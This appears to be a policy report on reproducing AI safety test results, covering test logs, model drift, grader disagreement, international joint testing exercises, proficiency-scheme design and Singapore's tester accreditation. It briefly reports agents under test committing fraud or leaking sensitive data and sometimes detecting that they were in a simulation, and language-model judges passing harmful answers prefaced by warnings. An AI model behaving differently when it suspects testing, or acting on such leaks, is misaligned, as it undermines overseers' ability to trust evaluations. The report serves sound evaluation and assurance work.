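The log can also show changes to scores. Suppose the insurer's chatbot passes 470 of 500 prompts, or 94%, against a threshold of 95%. The tester reviews the failures, decides that the grader wrongly failed 12 good answers and corrects their scores, which raises the total to 96.4%. The corrections may be right, but they turn a fail into a pass. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes an editing function that keeps the original score and can record who changed it and why. However, the tester can rewrite the log without that function. Giving the deployer a copy of the log before the review begins would make later changes easier to detect.

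### The record a second tester needs

A toolkit can record only what passes through it. If a tester connects Inspect to the insurer's chatbot, the log will show which chatbot was tested, but not necessarily the model inside it, its standing instructions or the documents it searched. The deployer has to supply these details. In four of the 2025 pilot's cases, participants had trouble because they couldn't trace what was happening inside the application.

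A second tester who wants to repeat the test needs the following:

| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact versions of the model and the application | The second tester may examine a newer product and mistake its changes for errors in the first test |
| Standing instructions (the system prompt) | One added sentence, such as "never discuss individual claims", can turn failures into passes |
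| Retrieval data: the documents the application could search | An answer that was correct under last month's refund policy looks wrong under this month's |
| Sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the wording is, and the maximum length of a reply | Replies may vary more in one test, or a lower length limit may cut off a warning at the end |
| Dataset version and the prompts used | The testers may ask different questions under the same benchmark name |
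| Grader, its version and its prompt | Identical replies may receive different scores |
| Number of runs and how the tester combined them | A reported 95% could be a single run, an average of ten or the best of ten |
| Versions of the toolkit, the connector and any custom code | A corrected software error may look like a change in the application |
| Date and time | Nobody can check whether the supplier updated the model before or after the test |

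Dataset versions are easy to confuse. In the Starter Kit, IMDA lists the prompt-injection test from CyberSecEval 4 as available in Moonshot, but Moonshot's documentation lists version 3 and a promised upgrade. The AI Verify Foundation also keeps Moonshot's test material separate from the program, in *moonshot-data*, so the program's version number may not identify which questions were used.

*Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, an announcement from the developer of the Kimi language models, is a good example of recording settings. It lists the temperature and maximum reply length for each published score, and one mathematics score is an average over 32 attempts. It also introduces a tool for checking whether other companies that host Kimi's open models run them correctly. A report on an application that uses an open model should therefore name the host as well as the model.

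### How far software and settings move scores

*dQwen3.5* (2026), a paper introducing a new group of language models, measured the effect of test software by rescoring other developers' models. The median difference between 18 of the new scores and the published ones was about two percentage points, but two coding results differed by roughly 13 points. Dream-7B had a published score of 57.9% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, but scored 44.5% in the new test, solving 73 problems instead of 95. The paper attributes the two large gaps to different choices about how the model generated its answers or how software processed them afterwards.

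These were ability tests of fairly small models, so differences on a safety test could be larger or smaller. Even a two-point difference between toolkits could decide whether a chatbot meets a 95% threshold. A confidence interval doesn't account for that difference because it covers only sampling error, which is about one point either way with 2,000 prompts and a score near 95%. More prompts would shrink that margin without reducing the difference between the two toolkits.

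*Dating the Model* (2026) summarises other researchers' findings that small changes in a prompt's format, such as different separators or spacing, can substantially affect performance. It also identifies another cause of variation, which is that some systems insert the current date into the hidden instructions. A tester who sends the same questions to such a system on two different days therefore sends the model different text.

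Even at a temperature of zero, when a model always chooses its most likely next word, its answers to the same prompt can vary. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order may depend on the hardware and on how many other customers' requests the server is processing. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

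A tester who controls the machine can remove much of this variation. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) used the same type of processor throughout, ran each test on one processor and eliminated random word choice. Repeated runs with the same prompt template then gave identical results. A tester of a hosted chatbot can't arrange these conditions.

Updates to the toolkit can change scores too. In October 2026, UK AISI corrected two Inspect graders that gave full marks whenever the reference answer became blank during processing. Another update changed the order of text and images in some prompts, and UK AISI warned that scores "may shift on rerun". The developers also fixed an error that could make models run through Hugging Face's software use another request's settings, so logs from before the fix could list settings that the model hadn't used.

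Two firms using the same faulty version of a toolkit would make the same errors. To check an important result, a second tester could first repeat the test with the version the first tester used, then grade the saved answers with different software.

### When the supplier changes the model

Many applications send each question over the internet to a model on its supplier's computers. The supplier may replace that model without changing its name, or withdraw it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists changes in model versions among the causes of unstable benchmark results. If the supplier offers dated versions, the deployer can specify one. Even with a complete record, though, the tester can repeat the test only while that version remains available.

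The grader can become unavailable in the same way. If OpenAI changes or withdraws GPT-4o, testers won't be able to rerun two of Moonshot's cookbooks exactly as they are now. Anyone can download and keep LlamaGuard-2-8B, so if it grades accurately enough, it is a safer choice for a test that somebody may need to repeat in two years.

The tester can still save the prompts, the replies, the grader's verdicts and the test software. The deployer can save the standing instructions, the filters, a copy of the documents and, if the application uses an open model, the model itself. Inspect also records the IDs that several suppliers give to each request, which may help a supplier find the request later. If the toolkit reaches the model through an application, the deployer may have to collect those IDs.

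Suppose the insurer's chatbot scores 96% in March and 91% in June on the same 500 prompts. The gap is about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The June tester can check whether the grading has changed only because the March replies were saved. The June grader also scores those replies at 96%, which suggests that the chatbot's replies have changed and the grading hasn't. If the insurer's records show no change to its instructions, filters or documents, and the connector and settings match, the most likely cause is an update by the supplier.

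A second firm can use saved replies to check the grading and arithmetic, but it has to trust the first firm's word that the chatbot gave those replies. The replies may also contain customers' personal data, so the contract should specify who can keep them and for how long.

### Proprietary platforms

In the 2025 pilot, most testers (10) ran their tests on their proprietary platforms. The others used a mix of custom scripts and their existing software libraries. One aim of the pilot was to identify improvements for Moonshot, but these firms had already invested in their own software.

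The AI Verify Foundation reports that testers struggled to install proprietary platforms inside deployers' networks in the short time available. They could still work from outside if the application accepted external connections or the deployer could share suitably protected data. In at least two cases, the deployer gave the tester access to a staging environment, a copy of the application used for trials.

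The testers who were reluctant to disclose their methods have a commercial reason to keep them secret, because a competitor could copy prompts and attacks that took months to develop. Secrecy also keeps the prompts from leaking to developers. Some testers also worried that disclosure would expose the internal design of the applications, which could help an attacker.

A testing firm has good reasons to keep its prompts and attacks private, but they don't justify withholding the whole record. The firm can disclose the model version, sampling settings, number of runs, date and software version without revealing its prompts. It can also name the grader and publish the grader's error rates while keeping the grading instructions confidential. If somebody disputes the result, a second firm could receive the prompts and instructions under a confidentiality agreement.

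Singapore's open toolkit makes a result easier to reproduce only if the tester uses it or discloses as much as it would reveal. A deployer who hires a firm with a proprietary platform should require the full test record in the contract, in a format that another tester can read without buying the platform.

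## Checking whether different testers get the same result

A full record of a test lets a second tester repeat it, but finding out whether the two testers agree requires giving both the same system and comparing their results. Laboratories that measure lead in paint routinely make this kind of comparison. AI testing has only a few published examples, most of them from government institutes.

### How laboratories compare their results

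In proficiency testing, an organiser gives several laboratories the same item, such as portions of one batch of paint, and scores their results against criteria it fixed beforehand. A laboratory that reports far too much lead may have a faulty instrument or a careless technician. Accreditation bodies such as France's Cofrac accredit organisers against the requirements in ISO/IEC 17043.

Laboratories also compare results in collaborative trials, which examine a test method. ISO/IEC do not usually count these as proficiency testing, because participants must have shown their competence in advance. The method is probably at fault if competent laboratories disagree, but if only one laboratory disagrees with the rest on a well-established method, the fault is probably in that laboratory. In AI testing, the methods are new and most testers are unproven, so either could cause a disagreement.

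### Scoring five testers

Suppose five firms test the same insurance chatbot. Each uses its own 200 prompts, covering the same kinds of question, and they report failure rates of 6.0%, 7.5%, 8.0%, 9.0% and 16.0%.

ISO (2022) explains how to score such results in ISO 13528, its standard on the statistics of proficiency testing. The usual measure is the z-score:

*z* = (*x* − *X*) / *σ*

Here *x* is the firm's result and *X* is the "assigned value", which the organiser treats as correct. The standard deviation *σ* is roughly the spread expected among competent testers. By convention, a z-score beyond 2 in either direction calls for an investigation, and one of 3 or more calls for corrective action.

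If nobody knows the chatbot's true failure rate, the organiser can use the median result, 8.0%, as the assigned value. The five results differ from it by 2.0, 0.5, 0, 1.0 and 8.0 percentage points, and the median of those differences is 1.0. Multiplying that median by 1.483 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for bell-shaped data, so *σ* is about 1.5 percentage points.

| Firm | Failure rate | z-score |
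|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0% | −1.3 |
| B | 7.5% | −0.3 |
| C | 8.0% | 0 |
| D | 9.0% | 0.7 |
| E | 16.0% | 5.4 |

Firm E is far beyond the action limit. With the ordinary mean (9.3) and standard deviation (3.9), its z-score would have been only 1.7, because an extreme result shifts the mean towards itself and increases the standard deviation. When there are only five firms, that method can't produce a z-score above 1.8, however extreme the result.

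The other four firms do not differ detectably. With 200 prompts and a failure rate near 8%, sampling alone gives each result a standard error of about 1.9 points. Firms A and D are 3.0 points apart, which is only 1.1 times the standard error of the difference between them, so a buyer shouldn't conclude that A is more lenient than D. The estimated spread of 1.5 is smaller than sampling alone should produce, which suggests that five results are too few to estimate it well. Using 1.9 instead gives firm E a z-score of 4.2, which is still beyond the limit.

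### When the majority is wrong

Firm E may have tested the wrong version of the chatbot or used a grader that counts polite refusals as failures, or it may be the only firm that got the correct result.

Suppose the organiser had built the chatbot to fail on 15% of these questions and had decided in advance to tolerate errors of up to 6 points. ISO allows an organiser to divide the tolerated error by three to get *σ*, which is 2 here. Firm E now has a z-score of 0.5, while the other four score between −3.0 and −4.5 and all need corrective action. Under consensus scoring, Firm E would have had to change its methods, even though it was the only accurate firm. The other four may have used the same lenient language model as a judge.

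ISO therefore sees advantages in choosing the assigned value and the criteria independently of the participants' results. In a paint test, the organiser can add a known amount of lead. In an equivalent AI test, the organiser would need to plant faults or measure existing ones itself.

### Three institutes and one model

In November 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes both published results for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024), so the results are little evidence of whether the two institutes would get the same result if they ran the same test.

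A better comparison came from the international network of such institutes, which ran a pilot that October and November. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The report on the pilot, International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, gives their scores on two public benchmarks:

| Institute | School mathematics (GSM8K), correct answers | Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0), F1 score |
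|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

On the mathematics test, all three institutes showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, but Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and found that their software extracted the final answers differently and that they had set different limits on the length of replies, which together caused the gap. Singapore's first result would have had a z-score of about −2.1 under the method used for the five firms. That is just enough to prompt an investigation, but three participants are too few for a reliable score.

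The reading test includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model invents an answer. The F1 score combines the share of the model's answer that is right with the share of the right answer that the model supplied. For this test, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The American team spent extra time improving its instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, while the other two used basic instructions that didn't ask for it. The American and British scores differed by 9.4 points, and the stated uncertainty of each was at most 0.4 points.

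Afterwards the institutes discussed registering their methods before testing. That would have revealed the different prompts, but it would have revealed the faulty answer extraction only if the plan had specified the software in detail.

### Ten languages and a lenient judge

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the network's second exercise, which took place in the months before February 2025. The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks.

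Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments, to see whether the environment affected the results. Singapore repeated the English test three times and the Japanese test twice, and judged the runs consistent enough to base the main analysis on a single run.

Grading was harder to reproduce. A language model judged every answer, and people from the institutes then reviewed them. The judge and the reviewers disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. They disagreed on at most 5% of answers in four of the ten languages. Often the tested model had given a warning followed by harmful information, and the judge had accepted the warning as sufficient.

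The Japanese institute's figures show how testers could agree on a wrong number. Human reviewers found 81 unacceptable answers among one model's responses to 400 prompts from AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark. The judge flagged only 41 of these, and no others. Firms that all used that judge would have agreed on a failure rate of about 10%, while the reviewers' rate was 20%. For the other model, the judge's rate was 2.8% and the reviewers' was 7.5%.

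Human reviewers also reached different verdicts on similar answers. Vij and colleagues describe a prompt about disabling copyright enforcement that produced similar answers in English and French. The English reviewer thought the answer was too vague to act on, but the French reviewer didn't. Over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in the answers, and differences between graders caused a smaller but significant share. Most languages had few reviewers, and in Telugu one person did all the annotation.

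Sometimes the correct verdict depended on the country. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canada's reviewers, who assessed the Cantonese answers, pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada. A tester in Canada and one in a country where the poem is still protected could therefore correctly reach opposite verdicts on the same answer.

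### Agents, tools and repeated attempts

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports one strand, in which Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages to see whether they would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Human graders found that one model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the other in about 23%. Two other models also acted as judges. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%.

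The graders also differed in how they handled doubtful cases, with some choosing pass or fail and others marking "not applicable". That choice can change the reported pass rate. If an agent passes 60 of 156 tasks and the grader marks 20 others not applicable, the pass rate is 38% with those 20 tasks included and 44% without them.

In the other strand, the British and Australian institutes and the European Union's AI Office tested two open models on hacking challenges. They ran baseline tests to make sure their set-ups were consistent, and then each varied different settings. The statistical model in the main analysis accounted for the AI model, benchmark, prompts, tools, token budget and temperature, but not for which institute ran the test, so the results are more informative about the settings than about the testers.

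It also measured repeatability. The models attempted each challenge ten times. On InterCode, a set of 79 challenges, one model solved 45 challenges on some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 39. A tester who made one attempt at each challenge could easily get a different list of solved challenges by repeating the test. The uncertainty in the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

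The effect of a setting depended on the model and the task. Korea ran the fraud and leakage tasks at eleven temperatures, five times each, and found no significant difference for the model it tested. But on the hacking challenges, higher temperatures significantly reduced one model's success rate and had no effect on the other's. Testers therefore can't safely leave temperature out of a procedure just because it made no difference in an earlier test.

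Singapore and South Korea ran the later exercise, on agents that leak data during routine work, in 2026. Singapore AI Safety Institute (2026) lists disagreement between human and automated graders about a task and its context as one of the problems that prompted the exercise.

### Few systems have been tested twice

The joint exercises mostly divided the work among institutes instead of having each repeat it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the documented roles of all ten members in the three published exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote fraud tasks, and Canada translated and graded answers, but neither is documented as having run the models itself in any of the three. This division may have been sensible, but it provides no evidence of whether Kenya and Canada would get the same results as the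 leaders.

Singapore's 2025 pilot with companies came close to comparing commercial testers, because two of its 17 applications had two testing firms each. The organisers did not collect the results from the two firms at Changi Airport, Guardrails AI and Prism Eval. Those results would not have been directly comparable anyway, because the firms ran different kinds of test.

Participants reported trouble repeating results in only three of the pilot's cases, but the other 14 applications may not have been more stable. The AI Verify Foundation notes that planning left little time to run the tests, and a firm that runs a test once won't discover that the result varies.

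Published results from different organisations are difficult to compare because the reports leave out too much. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) analysed 101,955 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result was missing.

### Designing a proficiency scheme for AI testers

It is unclear whether any organisation runs or plans a proficiency scheme for AI safety testers. Existing standards would allow one, because ISO/IEC 17043 uses "laboratory" for every type of body that assesses conformity, and ISO lists data sets among the items an organiser may send out. An organiser seeking accreditation would have to meet the standard's 2023 edition. The transition from the older edition ended on 31 May 2026, according to ILAC's *Publication of ISO/IEC 17043:2023* (2023), a notice from the former international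 association of laboratory accreditors.

The scheme would first need a reference application that doesn't change. For instance, the organiser could build an insurance chatbot around an open model, host it on its own computers, and freeze the instructions, filters and documents. The wording of the replies could still vary, provided the failure rates stayed the same. The organiser could check this by running the same large test before the firms start and after they finish.

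It would then plant faults, such as putting the wrong flood excess in a policy document or letting the chatbot reveal a claim to anyone who says they are the customer's spouse. To create a known failure rate, it could add software that replaces 8% of replies to questions about cancellation with a prewritten bad answer. The model will also have faults of its own, so experts would need to grade a large sample of the remaining replies. A firm that reports a real fault nobody planted should get credit for it.

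Three kinds of task would help separate the causes of disagreement:

| What each firm receives | What it does | What a wrong result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The same 500 saved replies | Grades them | A poor grader, or a different idea of failure |
| A secret set of prompts and access to the chatbot | Runs the prompts and grades the replies | A faulty connector or wrong settings, if the firm graded the saved replies well |
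| Access to the chatbot and a description of its users | Designs and runs its own tests | Weakness in choosing risks or finding faults |

The prompts and faults should stay secret until the round ends. Publishing them afterwards would let the firms learn from their mistakes, but the organiser would then need new ones for the next round.

The scoring rules should define a failure, specify how to treat cases marked "not applicable", and set the tolerated error in advance. Z-scores are suitable for comparing failure rates. For the firms' own tests, the organiser could count how many planted faults each firm found and how many of its reported faults were false.

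One round is not enough to judge a firm's skill at finding faults. Suppose the pass mark is seven of ten planted faults. A mediocre firm with a 50% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, would pass 17% of the time. If the organiser combined three rounds and required 21 of 30, that firm would pass only 2% of the time. A firm with a 70% chance per fault would pass 59% of the time, so a scheme that wanted to pass most such firms would need a slightly lower mark. Since Singapore's accreditations last one year, several small rounds a year would be more useful than one large one.

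### Obstacles and possible replies

Singapore has only five accredited firms, too few for a dependable consensus. Planting known faults largely solves this problem. The organiser can then compare each firm's results with the known faults instead of with other firms' results, so even a single firm could take part.

Firms may also refuse to reveal their methods, as some did in the pilot. But an organiser needs only a firm's results, its list of faults and enough of the run record to investigate an odd score. It could receive these in confidence and publish the scores under code numbers.

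Firms might share answers to avoid standing out. Thompson's (2006) protocol for chemistry laboratories includes a section on collusion and falsified results. The organiser could secretly give firms different versions of the chatbot, one with a planted failure rate of 8% and another with 14%, so that a copied result would often be wrong.

A firm may also assign its best people to a proficiency test and its junior staff to paying customers. To avoid this, a cooperative deployer could commission a test of the reference application as an ordinary customer, without telling the firm that it is a proficiency test. This would be a fairer check, but the organiser would have to pay for the work and get firms to agree in advance to occasional disguised tests.

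Making the reference application realistic is harder. In the 2025 agent exercise, some simulated tools didn't follow the conventions of the real ones, and agents sometimes detected that they were in a simulation. Better tools would help, but skill at testing an insurance chatbot is weak evidence of skill at testing a medical one, so a scheme would need several reference applications to match the different scopes for which firms seek accreditation.

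Several countries could share the cost, but they would first have to agree on what counts as harm. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in joint testing lead at least one category of harm or family of tasks, including its scoring. In the agent exercise, the automated judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Kenya had no control over how the tasks it wrote were scored. If a scheme were designed entirely in Singapore or London, the organiser's graders could mark a Kenyan tester wrong for recognising a local fraud that they had missed.

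The time required also limits how much testing a scheme can ask for. Many of the pilot's tests took deployers and testers a combined 50 to 100 hours, so a full round for five firms might take 250 to 500 hours, not counting the organiser's own work. Grading saved replies would take much less time. An organiser could start by having the accredited firms grade 500 replies that experts had already labelled, and find out within days whether the firms agree on what a failure is.

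## Getting accredited as a tester in Singapore

The AI Verify Foundation assesses each applicant to AI TAP separately, comparing the firm's testing services with written guidelines and examining the company itself. The published criteria do not require firms to show that they would get the same results as one another.

### Who can apply

AI TAP is open to companies that sell technical testing of generative AI applications as a service. According to the AI Verify Foundation, selling a testing product isn't enough. When a company licenses red-teaming software to banks, the banks choose the goals, set the pass mark and interpret the results. Those decisions require a competent tester, and the software's users could make them badly even if the software is good.

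A firm with its own software, such as AIDX, can still apply if it also tests for clients. AIDX's platform lets the user pick a model and version, then lists tests by risk, such as threatening content, cultural bias and personal data. Its chief executive, Yifan Jia, told a Korean newspaper that the full database holds about 10,000 test cases (정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ② AI도 출시 전 '안전검사'…AIDX가 키우는 싱가포르 제3자 검증 생태계*). A large library is useful, but an assessor would also need to know who wrote the cases, how many are variations on the same question and how AIDX chooses among them for each client.

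Firms pay nothing to apply or to be accredited, because the foundation wants to keep the barrier low for capable testers. It also offers accredited firms introductions to possible customers and a role in developing standards. Applicants still spend staff time on the assessment, which is a bigger burden for a firm of five people than for PwC.

### The technical assessment

The foundation accredits a firm for specific testing services, not for "AI testing" in general. The applicant states which services it offers, and the foundation checks each one against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit. The documented scope of the accreditation includes the risks for which the firm can test.

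Suppose a small firm claims to offer three services: testing the accuracy of chatbots that answer from company documents, running content-safety benchmarks, and red teaming for data leaks. For chatbot testing, an assessor could ask for a past report and check whether the firm agreed on thresholds before testing, asked questions outside the chatbot's subject, and tested the document search separately, as IMDA recommends. For the benchmarks, the assessor could ask how the firm checks its language-model judge against human graders. For red teaming, the firm might have to produce its log of failed attacks as well as successful ones. The firm could presumably pass on the first two services and fail on the third.

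The published criteria don't specify how many past tests an applicant must show, whether assessors watch a test in progress, or how good a service has to be to pass. The foundation does say that rigorous and transparent documentation is central to the assessment, and that firms must support their findings with clear evidence.

The Starter Kit is only an example of the guidelines the foundation may use. IMDA released its separate kit for AI agents on 14 October, the day the foundation announced the first accredited firms. If the foundation assessed those firms against the agent kit, it could only have used a draft. A deployer therefore can't assume that any of the five firms is accredited to test agents.

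### The four company checks

The other checks concern the business. For "good standing", the firm needs a relevant track record and a commitment to business activity in Singapore. The foundation also checks whether the firm is financially sustainable, has the operational capacity to do the work, and has capabilities that match its declared business scope.

A tester's financial health matters because the buyer often needs the tester again. If a hospital's chatbot fails a test and the developer repairs it, the hospital will want the same firm to repeat the test, and it may need the firm's records a year later if a patient complains. A firm that has closed can't provide the retest or the records. The check on capacity protects buyers from a firm that wins a contract by offering two experienced testers and then gives the work to trainees because those two are busy.

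The check on business scope makes firms show that they can deliver what they claim, according to Md Nur's *Singapore moves to certify AI testers as companies struggle to judge them*. A firm might exaggerate by offering tests of chatbots, medical devices and self-driving cars on its website when its staff have tested only chatbots.

The requirement for business activity in Singapore has less to do with competence, since an excellent tester in Toronto with no Singapore business would not meet it. A local presence makes it easier for a customer to enforce a contract and for the foundation to follow up a problem. It also serves the government's aim of building a testing industry in Singapore.

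Supplying a track record is hardest for new firms, since they need customers to build one and may need accreditation to win customers. The foundation's own testing programmes partly address this problem by pairing testers with companies that have real applications to test.

### From the pilot to the accreditation programme

Those programmes began with the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025), a one-page introduction for participants, lists three reasons for running it: contributing to future standards, helping the AI assurance market grow, and helping toolmakers plan their products. The pilot's testers worked in very different ways, and a company that wanted to hire one had no common standard for comparing them.

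The foundation and IMDA then opened the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which continues to match deployers with testers. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the Sandbox had supported the testing of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies by May 2026. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) counts these 30 from February 2025, when the pilot began, so the total appears to include the pilot's 17 applications. The Sandbox's latest group of case studies covers 13 more, which would account for the rest.

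The AI Verify Foundation already screened testers in the Sandbox to some extent, since it calls some of them "pre-qualified". When it announced AI TAP in May, it said the programme would build on insights from the Sandbox. GovInsider reports that the foundation intended to hold firms to a "meaningful and practical bar" based on best practice.

Over the following months, the foundation asked the industry what the assessment should cover. Md Nur reported in May that applications would open in the third quarter. If they did, the foundation took at most about three and a half months to assess its first five firms.

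### The first five firms

Before the launch, the foundation listed six firms as interested: AIDX, Asenion, Knovel Engineering, PwC, Resaro and Vulcan. Md Nur's list is the same except that it omits Asenion and includes Advai and Ernst & Young. In October, the foundation accredited only the five firms that appear on both lists. Asenion, Advai and Ernst & Young may have failed, may still be under assessment, or may never have applied. Without the number of unsuccessful applicants, outsiders can't tell how demanding the assessment was.

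Each firm's accreditation covers only specific competencies, but neither AsiaOne nor Chee lists them in their reports of the launch. Those reports give buyers five names but not the information they need to choose among them. Some of the firms' earlier work is public:

| Firm | Applications it has worked on |
|---|---|
| AIDX Tech | Job matching for Jobstreet; an emotional-support chatbot for children and young people; a health chatbot for Synapxe |
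| Knovel Engineering | An accounting application that uses AI agents; a voicebot for training medical students; an internal chatbot for managers at City Developments |
| PwC Singapore | PwC's work with the bank Standard Chartered in the 2025 pilot |
| Resaro | A legal question-answering application for the Singapore Academy of Law; Singapore Airlines' website assistant |
| Vulcan | A Thai company's internal chatbot; a retail chatbot restricted to approved answers; a manufacturer's chatbot |

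This table shows the testers' experience, not the scope of their accreditation. Vulcan, for example, tested the Thai company's chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. It could probably handle another Thai chatbot, but the foundation may have accredited it only for one kind of test in English. Similarly, Knovel worked on an accounting application with agents, but it may not be accredited to test agents. A buyer should ask to see the documented scope.

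All five firms had taken part in the pilot or the Sandbox. AIDX, Knovel, Resaro and Vulcan did nine of the 13 latest Sandbox cases between them. The foundation therefore had more than application forms to judge the firms by, and could have seen how they planned their work and dealt with clients.

### How AI TAP compares with ISO/IEC 17025

According to ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17025*, the standard that toy-testing laboratories follow, ISO/IEC 17025, applies to laboratories of any size. A five-person AI testing firm therefore wouldn't be too small.

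ISO and IEC wrote the standard for laboratories in general and left the details of each test to other documents, so a firm could use it alongside the Starter Kit. The comparison below uses the 2017 edition of the standard and the AI TAP criteria that the foundation published before the launch. The foundation's October notice has most of the same headings (technical competency, operational readiness, financial sustainability and good standing) and no new ones.

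| Subject | What a laboratory must do under ISO/IEC 17025 | Published equivalent in AI TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | Identify risks to its impartiality continually, and remove or reduce them | None |
| Staff competence | Set requirements for each role, train and authorise staff, and monitor their work | Partial: checks on testing services and capacity, but no separate requirements for staff |
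| Method validation | Show that methods it has developed or altered are fit for their purpose | Partial: comparison of services with guidelines |
| Measurement uncertainty | Identify the sources of uncertainty and evaluate them | None of its own, though the Starter Kit recommends repeated runs and confidence intervals |
| Proficiency testing | Compare its results with other laboratories' where this is available and appropriate | None |
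| Reporting | Identify the item, method, dates and results, and any departures from the method | Partial: clear evidence and rigorous documentation, but no published list of contents |
| Complaints | Follow a documented process, with uninvolved people making or reviewing the decision | None |
| Surveillance | Undergo periodic assessment by its accreditor, under ISO/IEC 17011 | Renewal every 12 months; no published checks in between |

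"None" means only that the foundation hasn't published a requirement. Its assessors may ask about complaints when they review a firm's operations, or about conflicts of interest when they consider its good standing, but a buyer can't rely on these checks without knowing they took place.

AI TAP looks strongest on surveillance. The 12-month limit is shorter than is usual in laboratory accreditation, and the foundation says that renewal lets firms show they have kept up with a changing field. Renewal also lets the foundation apply updated criteria to every firm within a year. How useful renewal is depends on whether the foundation repeats the full assessment or asks the firm to confirm that nothing has changed, and the published terms don't specify which.

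The missing impartiality requirement is more serious. Suppose a testing firm earns 60% of its income from one bank and also sells that bank advice on repairing its chatbots. The firm might lose the contract if its report is harsh, and might gain paid repair work if it reports moderate faults. ISO/IEC 17025 would require the firm to recognise both pressures and show how it deals with them. The firm might put different people in charge of testing and advice, and stop sales staff from seeing draft results. AI TAP's published criteria cover testing skill, finances and capacity, so the firm could qualify without addressing either pressure.

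The financial check could even favour the firm, because a large and steady client makes its income look secure.

### Checking that a test finds what it should

Method validation is the hardest requirement to apply to AI. Laboratories often use standard methods that others have already validated, so they only have to show that they can perform them properly. AI testers write many of their own tests, so they would have much more to validate under ISO/IEC 17025.

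The small firm's red teaming for data leaks could include every measurement that the Starter Kit recommends and still miss half of the leaks, because its attacks are unimaginative or its grader doesn't recognise a partly disguised account number. To validate the method, the firm could build a chatbot with 20 known leaks and count how many the test finds. If it finds 17, the method is probably useful for leaks of that kind, although with only 20 leaks the true detection rate could be from about 64% to 95%. If it finds nine, a clean result on a customer's chatbot would be weak evidence that the chatbot doesn't leak data.

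The foundation can compare a service with guidelines to confirm that the firm has included the recommended steps, but it would also need to ask for evidence of this kind to learn how many leaks those steps find.

ISO/IEC 17025 would also affect how the firm reports a borderline score, such as the earlier 190 passes in 200 against a threshold of 95%. A laboratory that reports a pass or fail must have a "decision rule" for how the verdict accounts for uncertainty, and the customer must agree to the rule unless the specification already contains one. Two AI TAP firms could apply different rules to those 190 passes and report opposite verdicts without breaking a published AI TAP requirement. ISO/IEC 17025 would not prevent this, but each firm would have to state its rule.

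Some parts of the standard are hard to apply to AI testing. A laboratory that measures lead can trace its results to reference materials with a known lead content, but there is no equivalent material for "harmful advice", and expert graders disagree about what counts as harmful. Under the standard, a laboratory that cannot rigorously evaluate a test's uncertainty estimates it from theory or from its experience with the method. An AI tester could calculate the sampling error exactly and then estimate the grader's errors from a sample that experts have checked.

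Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 wouldn't guarantee a good AI test. Its value depends on whether the accreditor's assessors can recognise when a test has been poorly validated, and few people have experience of both assessing laboratories and working with language models.

### Who checks the foundation

ISO/IEC 17025 sets requirements for the tester, and ISO/IEC 17011 sets requirements for the accreditor. Under the 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17011, the people who decide on an accreditation must be different from those who carried out the assessment. An accreditor can't offer the services it accredits, or consultancy that would compromise its impartiality. It must handle complaints and appeals, and publish the scope of every accreditation it grants. An accreditation cycle can last up to five years, with no more than two years between on-site assessments, or between equivalent assessments where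 a site visit makes no sense.

The duty to publish the scope of an accreditation would be especially useful in Singapore, because a hospital could check whether the foundation accredited Resaro to test medical accuracy or only something else.

An accreditor must also be able to suspend or withdraw an accreditation. The Singapore Accreditation Council's *CAB Status Update* records that the council accredited an information-technology laboratory run by CSA Group on 1 July 2026, and on 17 July suspended the laboratory's full scope for a year. The notice gives no reason, but a customer who looked up the laboratory in August would have known not to treat it as accredited. The council also publishes withdrawals, both voluntary ones and those it imposes.

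The foundation's description of AI TAP has no rules on suspension. The published terms don't cover what would happen before renewal in October 2027 if an accredited firm lost its three best testers in November 2026, or if a customer found that it had invented results.

Compliance with ISO/IEC 17011 is also the basis of the international agreement on mutual recognition. The foundation doesn't claim that foreign accreditors recognise AI TAP, so a German hospital group that wanted to use a chatbot tested in Singapore would have to evaluate the scheme for itself.

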